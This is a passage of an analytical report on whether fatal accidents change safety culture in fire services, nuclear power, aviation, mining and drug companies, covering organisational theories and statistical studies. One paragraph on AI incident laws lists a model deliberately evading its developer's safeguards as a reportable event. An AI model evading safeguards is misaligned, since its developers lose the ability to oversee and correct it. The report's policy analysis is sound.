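# Do Serious Accidents Change Safety Culture? Evidence from Fire Services, Aviation, Nuclear Power, Chemicals and AI Developers

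## What it means for an accident to change a safety culture

Fire departments, airlines, chemical plants and nuclear operators usually announce reforms after a fatal accident. Some researchers think the shock of a death permanently changes how people work, while others think the accident mainly gives leaders an occasion to adopt changes they already wanted. The same question now applies to incidents at companies that build advanced AI systems.

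In 2017, one San Antonio firefighter died inside a gym during a fire and another was severely injured. The Texas State Fire Marshal's Office investigated, judged the death preventable, and wrote a report whose stated goal was to challenge the department to meet national best practices. An inquiry like this leads to a list of changes to training, command rules and equipment, and perhaps a new chief. Regulators give plant managers much the same list. Years later, people disagree about why the changes happened. Brauer (2016), in *Fire department organizational culture*, concluded that a new chief had driven the changes in one Illinois department more than the death there had, though the death was a "catalyst and motivator".

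Settling a dispute like that takes some agreement on what "safety culture" is, what would count as changing it, and what "brought about" means.

### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals. Almost every manager favours safety when it requires no sacrifice, so the culture shows in decisions such as whether to stop a plant that is already two days behind schedule to check a pump that is making an odd noise.

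The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. According to *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units*, the IAEA attributed the accident to a poor safety culture at the plant and in Soviet society more widely. In 1988 INSAG made safety culture a basic principle for nuclear plants, but it still left the term open to interpretation and gave little guidance on how to assess it.

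The group's next attempt was the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known by its series number, INSAG-4. It defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear plant safety issues come first and get the attention "warranted by their significance". The IAEA kept the definition almost unchanged in the 2022 edition of its glossary.

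Strictly, that is a definition of a *good* safety culture. A plant that always puts production first also has shared beliefs and habits, and those are what an accident would need to change. The US nuclear regulator's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (NRC, 2011) comes closer to the point at issue, because it bases its definition on a collective commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals". *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, acknowledges that no universal definition exists and lists several competing ones, including "the way we do things around here".

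A harder problem is that nobody can see an attitude. INSAG-4 deals with this by assuming that attitudes leave traces, and it suggests where to look. Do staff follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available? When safety work delays a restart and staff worry about the delay, what do managers tell them? The advisory group also foresaw the reply it would get from everyone in the industry: "But this is what we do already". So it wrote an appendix of questions for organisations to put to themselves, and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist. (The problem did not go away quickly. Seven years later the IAEA (1998) admitted that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply the principle in practice.)

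INSAG-4 divides safety culture into the framework that management sets up and the response of the staff who work within it. Management can rewrite the framework quickly, but changing how staff respond is harder. INSAG-4 insists that good procedures are not enough if people carry them out "mechanically", without thinking about what the procedures are for. By that standard, a department that issues a new manual after a death has changed, at most, the framework.

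Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say in surveys, at one moment, about how seriously their organisation takes safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980 in a study of Israeli manufacturing. *Safety Doesn’t Happen by Accident* describes climate as employees' shared perceptions of the priority of safety relative to the organisation's other goals. *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety* observes that writers often use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably. The distinction matters here because a survey taken three months after a fatal accident measures climate, and may be a very poor guide to what the same crews will do three years later.

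### Serious incidents and near misses

A high-hazard organisation is one whose ordinary work can kill many people or do severe damage if it loses control. Nuclear plants, refineries and airlines clearly meet this definition. A fire service is a less clear case because it travels to hazards rather than running a hazardous operation, but its firefighters can die if they lose control of an incident.

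This report compares such different fields because their disasters involve similar organisational weaknesses. *Achieving greater resilience to major events* (Taylor, Carhart and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the published investigations of twelve major events in petrochemicals, nuclear power, civil engineering, transport and space flight. It found that the same organisational and cultural weaknesses recurred, and grouped them under ten themes, such as leadership, commercial pressure, the management of contractors and outside scrutiny. However, the review covered only failures, and organisations that never had a disaster may have had many of the same weaknesses. The pattern therefore justifies comparing industries but does not prove that the weaknesses caused the accidents.

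The term "serious incident" needs care because official bodies use it in opposite ways. In aviation, it means an event that had a high probability of becoming an accident but did not. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) writes in *30 years of investigating serious incidents* that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". Aviation authorities investigate these events, even when nobody is hurt, to prevent future accidents. But according to a working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, each state decides for itself which events qualify, so some are not investigated.

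The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, excludes near misses. Its definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, requires a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires harm for some reportable events but not others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists among them a loss of control that injures someone or does major property damage, but also a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Earlier amendments had limited some categories to events that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

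A comparison across industries needs a definition that covers both kinds. Here, a serious incident is an event that killed or injured people or did major damage, or a loss of control so grave that people investigated it as if it had. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An event can fit both definitions if control failed badly and only luck prevented serious harm. It counts here as a serious incident if the organisation treated it as one, because this report is about how organisations react.

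### Rules, leaders, behaviour and risk

Someone who claims that an accident changed an organisation may have any of four things in mind. The rules changed: there is a new procedure, with a date on it. The leaders changed. The behaviour changed, meaning what crews do on an ordinary night with no inspector present. Or the risk changed, meaning the chance that someone dies next year. (Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes a related cut through the middle of culture itself, into behavioural, corporate and psychological dimensions.)

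An accident can easily lead to new rules without changing behaviour, or change behaviour without reducing the risk that caused the accident. Suppose a refinery responds to an explosion by requiring a supervisor to sign a permit before any welding starts, but supervisors start signing a stack of permits at the beginning of each shift and otherwise work as before. Or suppose a fire department loses someone to a collapsing wall and then gets every firefighter to wear a seat belt. This may well save lives on the road, but the risk from collapsing walls is the same as before.

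Rules and appointments are documented, which makes them easy to count and tempting to report. Risk matters most but is the hardest to observe, because serious accidents in any single organisation are rare. Suppose a fire department loses one firefighter every twenty years on average, with deaths occurring independently at a constant rate. If nothing changes after a death, the chance that the next ten years pass without another is about 61% (e to the power of −0.5). If reforms halve the risk, the chance rises to about 78%. Ten years without a death therefore favour "the risk halved" over "nothing changed" by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1, which is close to no evidence.

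Investigators therefore rely instead on signs that accumulate faster. INSAG-4 suggests the number and severity of significant events at a plant, the backlog of work orders, and the length of time that safety systems are out of service. Everyday injuries accumulate faster still, but they are a poor substitute because a site can become very good at preventing falls while its pressure vessels corrode. Taylor and colleagues distinguish slips, trips and falls from the major events they studied.

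### Cause, trigger and pretext

An accident can play three roles in a reform. It is the *cause* if it produced both the idea and the will to carry it out. It is a *trigger* if it got an existing idea adopted sooner. It is a *pretext* if leaders cited it to justify a change that would have happened anyway.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a fire chief asks the city council for a dedicated safety officer at every large fire, and the council refuses two years in a row. Then a firefighter dies, and the council funds the position within a month. The chief says the reform was years in the making, and the union says it took a death. Both are right. The chief had prepared the plan, the death persuaded the council to vote for it, and without either there would have been no safety officer that year. Because the reform needed both, there is no sensible way to assign each a percentage of the credit.

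A better question is what would have happened without the accident, known as the counterfactual. Would the reform still have happened, and if so, how much later and in what form?

An accident's role depends mostly on how much later the reform would have come without it. If the reform would never have come, the accident caused it, or at least created the will for it. If the reform would have come in the same month anyway, the accident was a pretext. In all other cases the accident was a trigger, whether it brought the reform forward by six months or by fifteen years, though at fifteen years it is nearly a cause. If the council in the example would have given in after four more years, the death gave the city four extra years of safety officers. That is a real benefit, but much smaller than the permanent change that speakers at a memorial would credit to the death.

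Even if an accident only triggers a reform, it can be the whole cause of the form that reform takes, including the parts that make little sense. Without the death, the council might have paid for one safety officer to cover the whole city. After it, the council might pay for one in every district, or only for fires in the type of building where the firefighter died.

Firehouse's *FDNY, Twin Towers and Organizational Change* describes the collapse of the World Trade Center as "an occasion for change" in New York's fire department, whose leaders went on to turn an insular organisation into an outward-looking one. The attack was a trigger, as that phrase suggests, only if somebody had wanted an outward-looking department before September 2001. If the leaders got the idea afterwards, because of what had happened, the attack was a cause.

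We can't observe what the department would have done if the firefighter had lived, so the evidence is indirect. Budget requests, minutes and draft rules from before the accident show which ideas people were already discussing, but they don't prove that adoption was near, since many proposals go unadopted for decades. Similar organisations that had no accident give some idea of when the reform would have happened anyway, but they may have acted because they heard about the accident.

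Memory is weaker evidence than either. Taylor and colleagues warn accident investigators about "the illusion of retrospective determinism", Henri Bergson's phrase for the way an event seems inevitable once it has happened. They are writing about the causes of accidents, but people can make the same mistake about reforms. The chief who finally got the safety officer will remember the reform as inevitable, and a crew who buried a colleague will date the change to the funeral.

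### Four questions to put to a reform

Whether an accident caused a reform is separate from whether the reform did any good. A reform can save lives for thirty years even if leaders only used the accident as a pretext, while one that the accident did cause can disappear within two years. Four questions cover both the cause of a reform and its effects.

1. **Was the reform proposed before the accident, and by whom?** An earlier proposal rules out the accident as the source of the idea. The proposer's identity matters as well. If the leaders who adopted the reform had been asking for it all along, the accident was a trigger or a pretext. If a union or a regulator had been asking and those leaders had been refusing, then the accident may have changed their minds, and it deserves more of the credit.

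2. **Does it address the causes that the investigators found?** A department whose firefighter died because nobody knew where he was, and which then buys new engines, was probably shopping for engines already. A good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigation may be shallow. Taylor and colleagues note that some inquiries still stop at "procedures were not followed" and never ask why. A reform can fit such a finding perfectly and miss the problem.

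3. **Did behaviour or risk change, or only documents?** A new rule shows that somebody wrote a rule. Evidence of more than that has to come from people at work: observation, audits, equipment records, or what crews do when the procedure is slow and the shortcut is safe nine times out of ten.

4. **Was it still in force years later?** The useful time to look is after the leaders who introduced the reform have left and at least one tight budget has passed. The manual is the wrong place to look, since a rule can stay in print long after the last person stopped following it.

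## Theories of how accidents change organisations

Sociologists and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about how accidents change organisations. Some of their theories predict real change, some predict that people will use the accident to get what they already wanted, and others predict that little will change or that the change won't last. Few of these writers asked the four questions directly, so readers have to infer most of the predictions from the mechanisms they described.

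### When a disaster breaks a belief

The British sociologist Barry Turner worked out in detail how a disaster could change a culture. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he examined public inquiries into three major disasters and concluded that all three had been building up for years. He expanded the argument in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978).

Turner's model has six stages. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions based on them. During an "incubation period", events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. A precipitating event exposes them, the disaster follows at once, and rescuers make the first hurried adjustments. In the last stage, which Turner called cultural readjustment, an inquiry reports and people revise their beliefs and precautions to fit what they have learned.

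The incubation period can last for years because people explain the warnings away. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists the reasons Turner gave, including rigid beliefs, a "decoy" problem that distracts from a bigger one, disregard for complaints from outsiders, and reluctance to fear the worst. Suppose the neighbours of a chemical plant complain for years about a smell of gas, and the managers, who believe the pipework is sound, blame the drains. Each complaint is weak enough to fit the managers' belief, so they may not question it until there is an explosion.

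If Turner is right, somebody probably raised the problem before the accident, but managers ignored them, as happened with those neighbours. We should also expect the reform to address the causes, and behaviour to change because beliefs have changed. The reform should last until the new beliefs also become outdated, when another incubation period can begin.

Turner himself made the best objection to this hopeful reading. He thought that inquiry recommendations turn an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one, which the culture can then absorb. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, later cited this as a barrier to learning. For example, a plant will decide how often to inspect its pipes, because that question has an answer and a budget line, and leave unanswered the harder question of why nobody listened to the neighbours, which is nobody's obvious responsibility. Turner also observed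 that powerful groups define which hazards count, so a readjustment may stop where it would embarrass them.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker raises a different objection. According to Ansell's *Disaster Incubation*, Dekker finds Turner too mechanistic and too inclined to look for the broken component. Dekker thinks organisations drift away from safe practice because they constantly juggle competing demands. If so, there may be no single false belief for a disaster to overturn, and the drift will resume as soon as the demands return.

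Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two kinds of learning that can follow an error. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, used the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which turns on the heat when the room gets cold. This is single-loop learning, which corrects an error within existing rules and goals. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 degrees was the right setting.

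A real accident report, retold in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009), shows the difference. A maintenance worker fell off a ladder, and the report found that the worker, the employee in charge and the supervisor had all failed to follow the accident prevention manual. The next steps included appointing a full-time safety person to communicate the company's expectations better. Nobody seems to have asked why three people at different levels had all ignored the manual, or whether the manual was any good.

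Argyris thought double-loop learning was rare, although people often list him and Schön among the optimists because this kind of learning could change a culture. He argued that most organisations suppress it, usually without realising, because questioning a goal gets somebody into trouble. At a large newspaper he described, managers treated work as a contest with one another and hoped that a new structure and a new financial information system would fix this. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones remained, hidden inside the new system. The managers admitted that the system had made these errors less likely to be dealt with.

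Quick fixes also make people less likely to look for deeper ones. Lyneis and Madnick cite research on hospital nurses who found solving problems on the spot so satisfying that they were less motivated to raise the underlying causes with their superiors. We would therefore expect the usual reform after an accident to be stricter enforcement of an existing rule. This will satisfy a shallow inquiry and improve behaviour for as long as somebody is checking. Reforms that change a goal should be rare, but only they should last once the checking stops.

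Single-loop reforms, which correct behaviour without questioning the organisation's goals, are sometimes enough because the existing rule is sound. If a firefighter dies because he wasn't wearing a seat belt, the department can get people to wear seat belts without rethinking its purpose. It is also too easy to call a reform "single-loop" after it has failed, so a fair test would classify reforms before looking at their results.

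Turner and Argyris were mostly concerned with what happens inside organisations. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what happens outside them, among legislators, regulators and pressure groups. He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on policymakers' agenda. A hazard that kills people one at a time can go without political attention for decades. If thirty people die in an afternoon, many people hear about the hazard at once, and policymakers become more willing to listen to groups that were already asking for change.

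This mechanism favours reforms that somebody had proposed earlier, especially somebody whom the decision-makers had been refusing. It explains much less about what happens once the vote is over. And attention follows the number of deaths and the available pictures, so a near miss with exactly the same lesson may attract none. (Birkland went on to study which disasters actually changed the law, a separate matter from which ones people noticed.)

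### Solutions waiting for a problem

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) suggested in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* that people often have a solution before they find a problem for it, whereas the theories above all assume that the problem comes first. They described organisations as containing, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". In their model, a meeting at which something has to be decided is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they already have. The decision depends heavily on who attends.

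Cohen and colleagues had universities in mind. They called them "organized anarchies" because members are unsure what the goals are, how the work produces its results, or who will take part. The model fits a fire department better in the weeks after a death, when lawyers, union officials, council members, relatives and reporters all get involved in decisions the chief used to make. At other times, the department's ranks and chain of command seem to make it a poor fit.

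The political scientist John Kingdon built directly on the garbage can model to explain how governments choose policies, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). He described three separate streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to regard as problems, and Mallinson (2024) lists focusing events and changes in statistics among the things that affect it. The policy stream contains solutions that specialists have been working on. The politics stream contains elections, changes of government and the public mood. Occasionally the three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.

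The imaginary fire chief who was twice refused a safety officer at every large fire illustrates the three streams. In the problem stream, injuries at large fires have risen slowly for five years, but the figures are in a report that no council member reads. In the policy stream, the chief has a plan with a job description and a price, the union wants an extra firefighter on every engine but hasn't worked out the cost, and a salesman has been calling about a radio tracking system. In the politics stream, the mayor is up for re-election in the spring and wants the union's endorsement, and the council member who blocked the chief's plan has just retired.

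For a few weeks after a firefighter dies, the council badly wants to vote for something, and the chief's plan for safety officers is the only one ready. Designing a better plan would take longer than the council's attention will last, so the council approves the chief's.

Nine months later, the investigators report that the firefighter died because the city's records didn't show that the owner had removed a load-bearing wall. A safety officer might have helped a little, but accurate building records would have helped far more. Nobody had prepared a plan to improve the records, and the council has since moved on to debating a stadium.

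If the same death had happened two years earlier, the hostile council member would still have been in office, the mayor would have just won an election, and the chief would not yet have costed his plan. The chief would probably have got a memorial and a feasibility study. The death is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in outcome.

Kingdon's theory clearly predicts that a reform adopted after an accident was proposed beforehand, and that the people who adopt the reform will often be its old supporters. Whether it addresses the accident's causes is partly luck, because the plan existed before anyone knew what the causes would be. The theory explains adoption, but it explains very little about whether crews then work differently, or for how long.

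Old proposals are weak evidence for Kingdon's theory because specialists suggest ideas constantly, and a determined historian could find an earlier version of almost any reform.

### Blame, ceremony and complexity

Suppose the window opens and the council adopts a reform. Several writers give reasons to think that even then not much will change.

Scott Sagan, who studied near misses with nuclear weapons, thought that organisations have trouble finding out what went wrong. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) summarises the obstacles he identified: the causes are ambiguous, the investigation is politicised, people cover up their mistakes, and organisations keep secrets both internally and from their competitors. An accident investigation can end careers, so everyone who knows something has a reason to be careful about saying it. When the evidence allows several explanations, the one that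 blames a junior employee, or one who died, is convenient for almost everyone who still works there.

On Sagan's account, a reform may closely match the official findings because the same interests shaped both, so comparing the two is an unreliable way to judge the reform. Behaviour may even get worse, since staff who see a colleague punished learn to report less.

The strongest reply comes from researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Karlene Roberts studied the strategies that nuclear-powered aircraft carriers use to avoid accidents. Others in this school describe habits such as a constant preoccupation with failure and a willingness to defer to whoever has the expertise. If some organisations manage this, then the politics of blame is common but not inevitable. Cooke proposes encouraging people to report many more small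 incidents and learning from those. This seems promising to the extent that people face less blame when nobody was hurt. He also reports an objection from critics of the high-reliability school that deaths from friendly fire suggest not every military organisation is as reliable as the carriers Roberts studied.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from the actual work. A hospital, a school or a refinery gains legitimacy from having a safety committee whether or not the committee affects anything. Outsiders' expectations rise sharply after an accident, so the theory predicts that organisations will quickly add committees, job titles and policies, while staff continue to work much as before.

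The theory also implies that ceremonial reforms may survive longer on paper than real ones, which are expensive and annoy people. A reform that exists only for show costs little and gets in nobody's way, so nobody has much reason to abolish it. An evaluator who counts the reforms still in the manual ten years later could therefore be counting the least important ones.

But a structure created for show can come to have real effects. A safety director appointed to impress the regulator may take the job seriously, gain allies on the board and begin to stop work. Unions, inspectors and courts can also hold the organisation to its written rules.

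Lee Clarke, another sociologist, applied a similar suspicion to emergency plans. He called some of them "fantasy documents" because they claim to control disasters so large or unfamiliar that nobody has the experience to know whether the plan would work. A plan to clean up an enormous oil spill in rough seas may be one. Such a plan reassures the public and lets the operation continue. On this view, a thick new emergency plan after an accident would be evidence about public relations. One objection is that people can rehearse plans, and a rehearsal that goes badly can show them what the plan left out without the harm of a real disaster. Clarke's argument is also weaker where experience is plentiful. A fire department has attended thousands of house fires and can base its manual for them on that experience.

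Perrow's argument applies even to organisations with honest managers and careful staff. *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes two features of some technologies. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts can affect each other in more ways than anyone can foresee. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble spreads quickly from part to part, with little slack in which to stop it. In a system with both, several small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that the operators can't understand in time. Better training and safety devices don't remove this kind of accident, and every added alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest. According to Cooke, Perrow thought that achieving a safety culture was a sincere goal but a fantasy.

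If that is right, a reform could pass all the tests of sincerity, change how everyone works, and stay in force for thirty years, yet leave the risk of the worst accident roughly unchanged. Reducing that risk would require simpler designs, more slack, or not building the system at all.

Cooke describes Wolf's (2001) attempt to test this. Wolf measured the complexity of 36 oil refineries by counting features such as process units and the connections between them. The more complex refineries tended to spill hazardous materials more often, which modestly supports Perrow. Complexity had no significant correlation with the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses across the whole group, although the complex refineries with many spills did have higher rates. Wolf had no measure of how reliably each refinery was run, so the study gives little evidence on whether culture matters. Some of the simpler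 refineries reported no spills and supplied no injury data, and Cooke wonders how well they were reporting.

Perrow himself wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that someone could have prevented, and that only "a substantial minority" came from small failures combining unexpectedly. He later attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisational and ultimately sociocultural factors. His theory therefore implies that changing culture can achieve only so much in certain systems, but that most accidents are preventable. Critics have also noted that people can avoid responsibility for an accident by calling it unavoidable.

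### Why the effort fades

None of these theories explains precisely why a sincere reform aimed at the right cause should wear off. Two simulation models are attempts to do so. Both use system dynamics, a method that represents an organisation as stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or drains away over time, such as a backlog of work or the habit of following rules, and a flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls. Stocks change gradually, and this delay means that people often react to a situation that has already changed.

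Lyneis and Madnick, both at MIT, simulated a generic organisation over 36 months. In their model, the incident rate depends on how good the safety rules are and how closely people follow them. Following the rules is a habit, so they modelled it as a stock, a quantity that builds up or declines over time. Fear for one's own safety and pressure from managers raise it, while pressure to get the work done lowers it.

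In the modellers' first run, incoming work rises permanently by 5% in the fifth month. Workers fall behind and skip safety tasks to catch up, and incidents increase. Fear alone is too weak to reverse this. When the modellers add managers who respond to incidents by enforcing the rules, safety returns almost to its starting level, and the organisation hires the extra staff it needs.

Then they made the workload fluctuate at random, with a standard deviation of 5% and no change in the average. Around month 20, a chance build-up of work started a slow decline, and the organisation never fully recovered, even though its average workload was lower than in the first run.

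Safety shortcuts return after managers demand full compliance because staffing levels have come to depend on them. When people skip safety checks, each job takes less time. Managers see how long jobs take and, with a lag of about six months, adjust the number of staff to match. There are then too few people to do the work with the checks. A manager who demands full compliance gets it for a while, but the work piles up and people start skipping checks again.

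Lyneis and Madnick also simulated a policy of staffing as if everyone would follow every rule. Incidents fell and stayed low, but productivity was much lower. Learning from incidents also helped, but without adequate staffing the benefits were temporary. Better rules reduced incidents, but managers then relaxed and people stopped following those rules. By month 36, many of the gains had disappeared. With both learning and adequate staffing, the simulated managers never needed a crackdown.

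The second model, from 2024, deals with rarer and worse events. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, drew on a study of drug companies whose focus swung between safety and innovation. Their model has two main stocks, attention and safety knowledge. A serious error makes attention shoot up. Between errors, attention drains away at a rate proportional to how much is left:

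dA/dt = −A/T, so A(t) = A₀e^(−t/T)

Here A is attention, A₀ is its level just after the error, and T is the average time it takes to fade. If T were twelve months (an illustrative figure), half the extra attention would be gone in a little over eight months and about 95% of it in three years.

Knowledge changes more slowly than attention. It grows while the organisation's focus on safety, which depends on attention, is above the current level of knowledge, and it shrinks once focus falls below that level. Knowledge therefore peaks when focus has fallen to the same level, well after attention has started to fall. In this model, more knowledge means a lower chance of error, so the organisation is safest just as its knowledge begins to decline, and anyone who evaluated the reforms then would report a success.

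In a 100-month run of the model with a single error at month 20, attention spikes and knowledge rises gradually, then both fall back to zero. A more severe error raises both further, but they still decline. In another version, where attention responds to the chance of an error rather than to a one-off shock, the ups and downs get smaller and knowledge settles slightly above its starting point.

Both models offer a mechanism by which a reform can decay even when nobody is cynical or stupid, but neither is evidence that real safety efforts fade. Liu and Triantis built the fading into their equation for attention, and they say plainly that they haven't validated the model against real data. Lyneis and Madnick assumed that work pressure erodes compliance, which has good support in other research, but their organisation is imaginary. It also has several incidents a month, so its managers get regular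 reminders that a fire department losing somebody every twenty years would not.

Neither model includes a reform that works without anybody paying attention to it, though some reforms nearly do. A sprinkler system needs maintenance, but it doesn't depend on whether the building manager remembers the last fire. If the models are right about habits, new equipment should last longer than new procedures after an accident, and procedures should last longer when staff are provided to carry them out than when they are only announced in a memo.

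## Statistical studies of accidents before and after

Accident records are needed to test whether real safety efforts fade as simulations suggest they might. Since the 1990s, economists and management researchers have pooled records from mines, airlines, railroads and reactors to find out whether organisations have fewer accidents after a serious one than they otherwise would have. Most report that they do, at least for a while, but some of the improvement could have appeared even if nobody had learned anything.

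### Two ways to misread a safety record

If 100 chemical plants each have a 10% chance of an accident in any year, about ten will have one this year. If those ten then announce reforms that have no effect, about one of them will have another accident next year. Accidents at the reformed plants will have fallen from ten to one, and their managers could report a 90% improvement to their boards even though the reforms did not cause it.

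A more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually bad one even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose ten of 100 plants have an accident one year and adopt reforms, and one of the ten has an accident the next year. Their record could hardly have got worse, because they were chosen for having just had an accident. A fairer test is to compare them with the other 90 plants. If about nine of those have an accident in the same year, the rate is 10% in both groups, so the reformed plants did no better than the rest.

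Real plants aren't equally dangerous, which makes the comparison harder. Suppose half the plants have a yearly risk of 5% and the other half 15%. The dangerous plants have most of the accidents, so the plants that had one this year will have an average risk of 12.5% next year, against 9.7% for the others. If a reform cut the first group's risk by a fifth, to 10%, a researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that it had achieved nothing. To avoid both mistakes, researchers have to allow for how dangerous each plant was to begin with.

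A long clean record can mislead people too. For an organisation that expects one disaster in 20 years, like the fire department described earlier, the chance of a clean decade is 61% if nothing has changed and 78% if reforms have halved the risk. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should put the chance that the reforms worked at only 56% after ten clean years. It would take about 92 clean years to reach odds of ten to one that they worked.

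Pooling data from many organisations avoids this problem. Among a hundred such organisations, we would expect about 50 disasters in a decade if nothing changed and about 25 if all of them had halved their risk, a difference much too large to attribute to chance. But the result is an average, which may not describe any particular fire department or refinery.

### The standard equation

Most of these studies use some version of the same regression, a calculation that estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors while the others stay constant. For organisation i in year t, it looks roughly like this:

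Accidentsᵢₜ = a + b·Ownᵢₜ + c·Othersᵢₜ + d·Experienceᵢₜ + controls + error

*Own* is the number of accidents the organisation had before year t. *Others* is the number the rest of its industry had. *Experience* is how much work the organisation had done by then, such as miles flown or tonnes of coal dug. The constant a sets the starting level, the controls include size and age, and the error is whatever remains, including luck.

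The coefficient b matters most. If b is −0.2, an organisation with one more past accident has 0.2 fewer accidents a year than an otherwise similar organisation. Researchers read a negative b as a sign that organisations learn from their own accidents, and a negative c as a sign that they learn from those of others. A negative d means that organisations get safer with practice. Without that term, accidents could appear to cause an improvement that came from doing the job more often.

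Researchers also have to decide how many years of past events to include in *Own*. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) tried several options for American airlines in *Learning from Complexity*. Their equation fitted best when they counted only the previous three years, giving full weight to events from the most recent year, two-thirds to those from the year before, and one-third to those from the year before that. It fitted worse when they counted every event back to the start of their data, which is a modest sign that old accidents stop mattering.

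### How long the effect lasts

Coal mines provide the clearest figures on how the effect of an accident fades. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Peter Madsen studied fatal accidents in American mines from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that mines learn both from their own disasters and from those of other mines. His data covered 938 fatal incidents and 20,864 mines, according to a summary by BYU, his university at the time. A fatal accident cut the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then began to fade and was gone about five years after the accident. Madsen had expected mines to learn from disasters, but was surprised by how soon the effect disappeared.

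The 85% reduction is less certain than it sounds, because a second fatal accident at the same mine is very rare with or without learning. Madsen put the average at one fatal accident per mine every 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines watched for two years each would have seven or eight more fatal accidents in total, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. This calculation is rough because mines that have had a death are probably larger or more dangerous than average, which would raise both numbers, and because some of the 938 accidents were at the same mines. But the estimate may still depend on a difference of only a handful of accidents.

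Mine closures also complicate these studies. A mine that shuts for months after a disaster has no deaths while it is shut, and one that closes for good will never have a second accident. Unless researchers adjust for hours worked, they will mistake both kinds of closure for evidence that operators learned from the accident.

Madsen attributed the fading to turnover, which was 37% a year in mining. If miners leave at that rate regardless of how long they have worked there, about 40% of those employed at a mine when somebody died would still be there two years later, and about 10% after five years. That closely matches the timing of the fade. But the explanation is a conjecture, because Madsen's data could not show why mines learned or forgot. Inspectors and newspapers also lose interest within about five years, which would fit the timing too.

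The effect on other mines was much smaller but may prevent more accidents in total. BYU reports that a fatal accident lowered the likelihood of another at any mine in the country by about 2.5 to 3%. The data contain about 39 fatal incidents a year, so that reduction would prevent about one a year, whereas an 85% cut at a single average mine would prevent about one every 300 years. The wider effect strengthened three or four years after the accident, when the effect at the original mine was already fading, and then tapered off. The summary suggests that tighter regulation was the likely reason, which fits the delay because new rules take years to write. However, an effect of 3% is hard to separate from anything else that made every mine slightly safer in those years.

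*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organisations that launch vehicles into orbit, using the success or failure of each launch as the outcome. It found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly. The size of the failure also affected how well organisations learned from it. These results are compatible with the coal mine findings, because lessons from failure can last longer than lessons from success and still fade within a few years.

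*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) used the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia to develop a theory of how organizations learn from serious errors and then forget, and tested it on drug companies from 1997 to 2004. Of the 146 companies in the sample, 48 had a serious error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. An error counted as serious if a company had to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve a new one, or a drug's label had to carry a new boxed warning. Liu and Triantis drew on this study in their simulation of attention and safety knowledge.

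After a serious error, companies applied for far fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. Later they became less cautious and turned back towards innovation, which made further errors more likely. Francisco Polidoro, one of the researchers, said that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a firm can be equally good at caution and innovation.

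This is some of the best evidence that organisations change their priorities, because it records how companies spent their time and money as well as whether anyone was harmed. But a company whose drug the regulator has just refused may need to run another trial to get it approved, whatever its managers think about safety, and its testing would fall once that trial ended. A company that was only trying to get its drug approved would therefore show much the same rise and fall in testing as one that learned to take more care and later forgot.

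### Which accidents organisations learn from

If reforms fixed the causes that investigators found, the same kind of accident should become rarer afterwards. Haunschild and Sullivan could check this with data on the accidents and incidents of American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Their main analysis covered 1,781 "firm-years" (a firm-year is one airline in one year). In their data, an accident killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft, while an incident was a less serious event that affected safety or could have. The researchers sorted the causes assigned by official investigators into 23 types.

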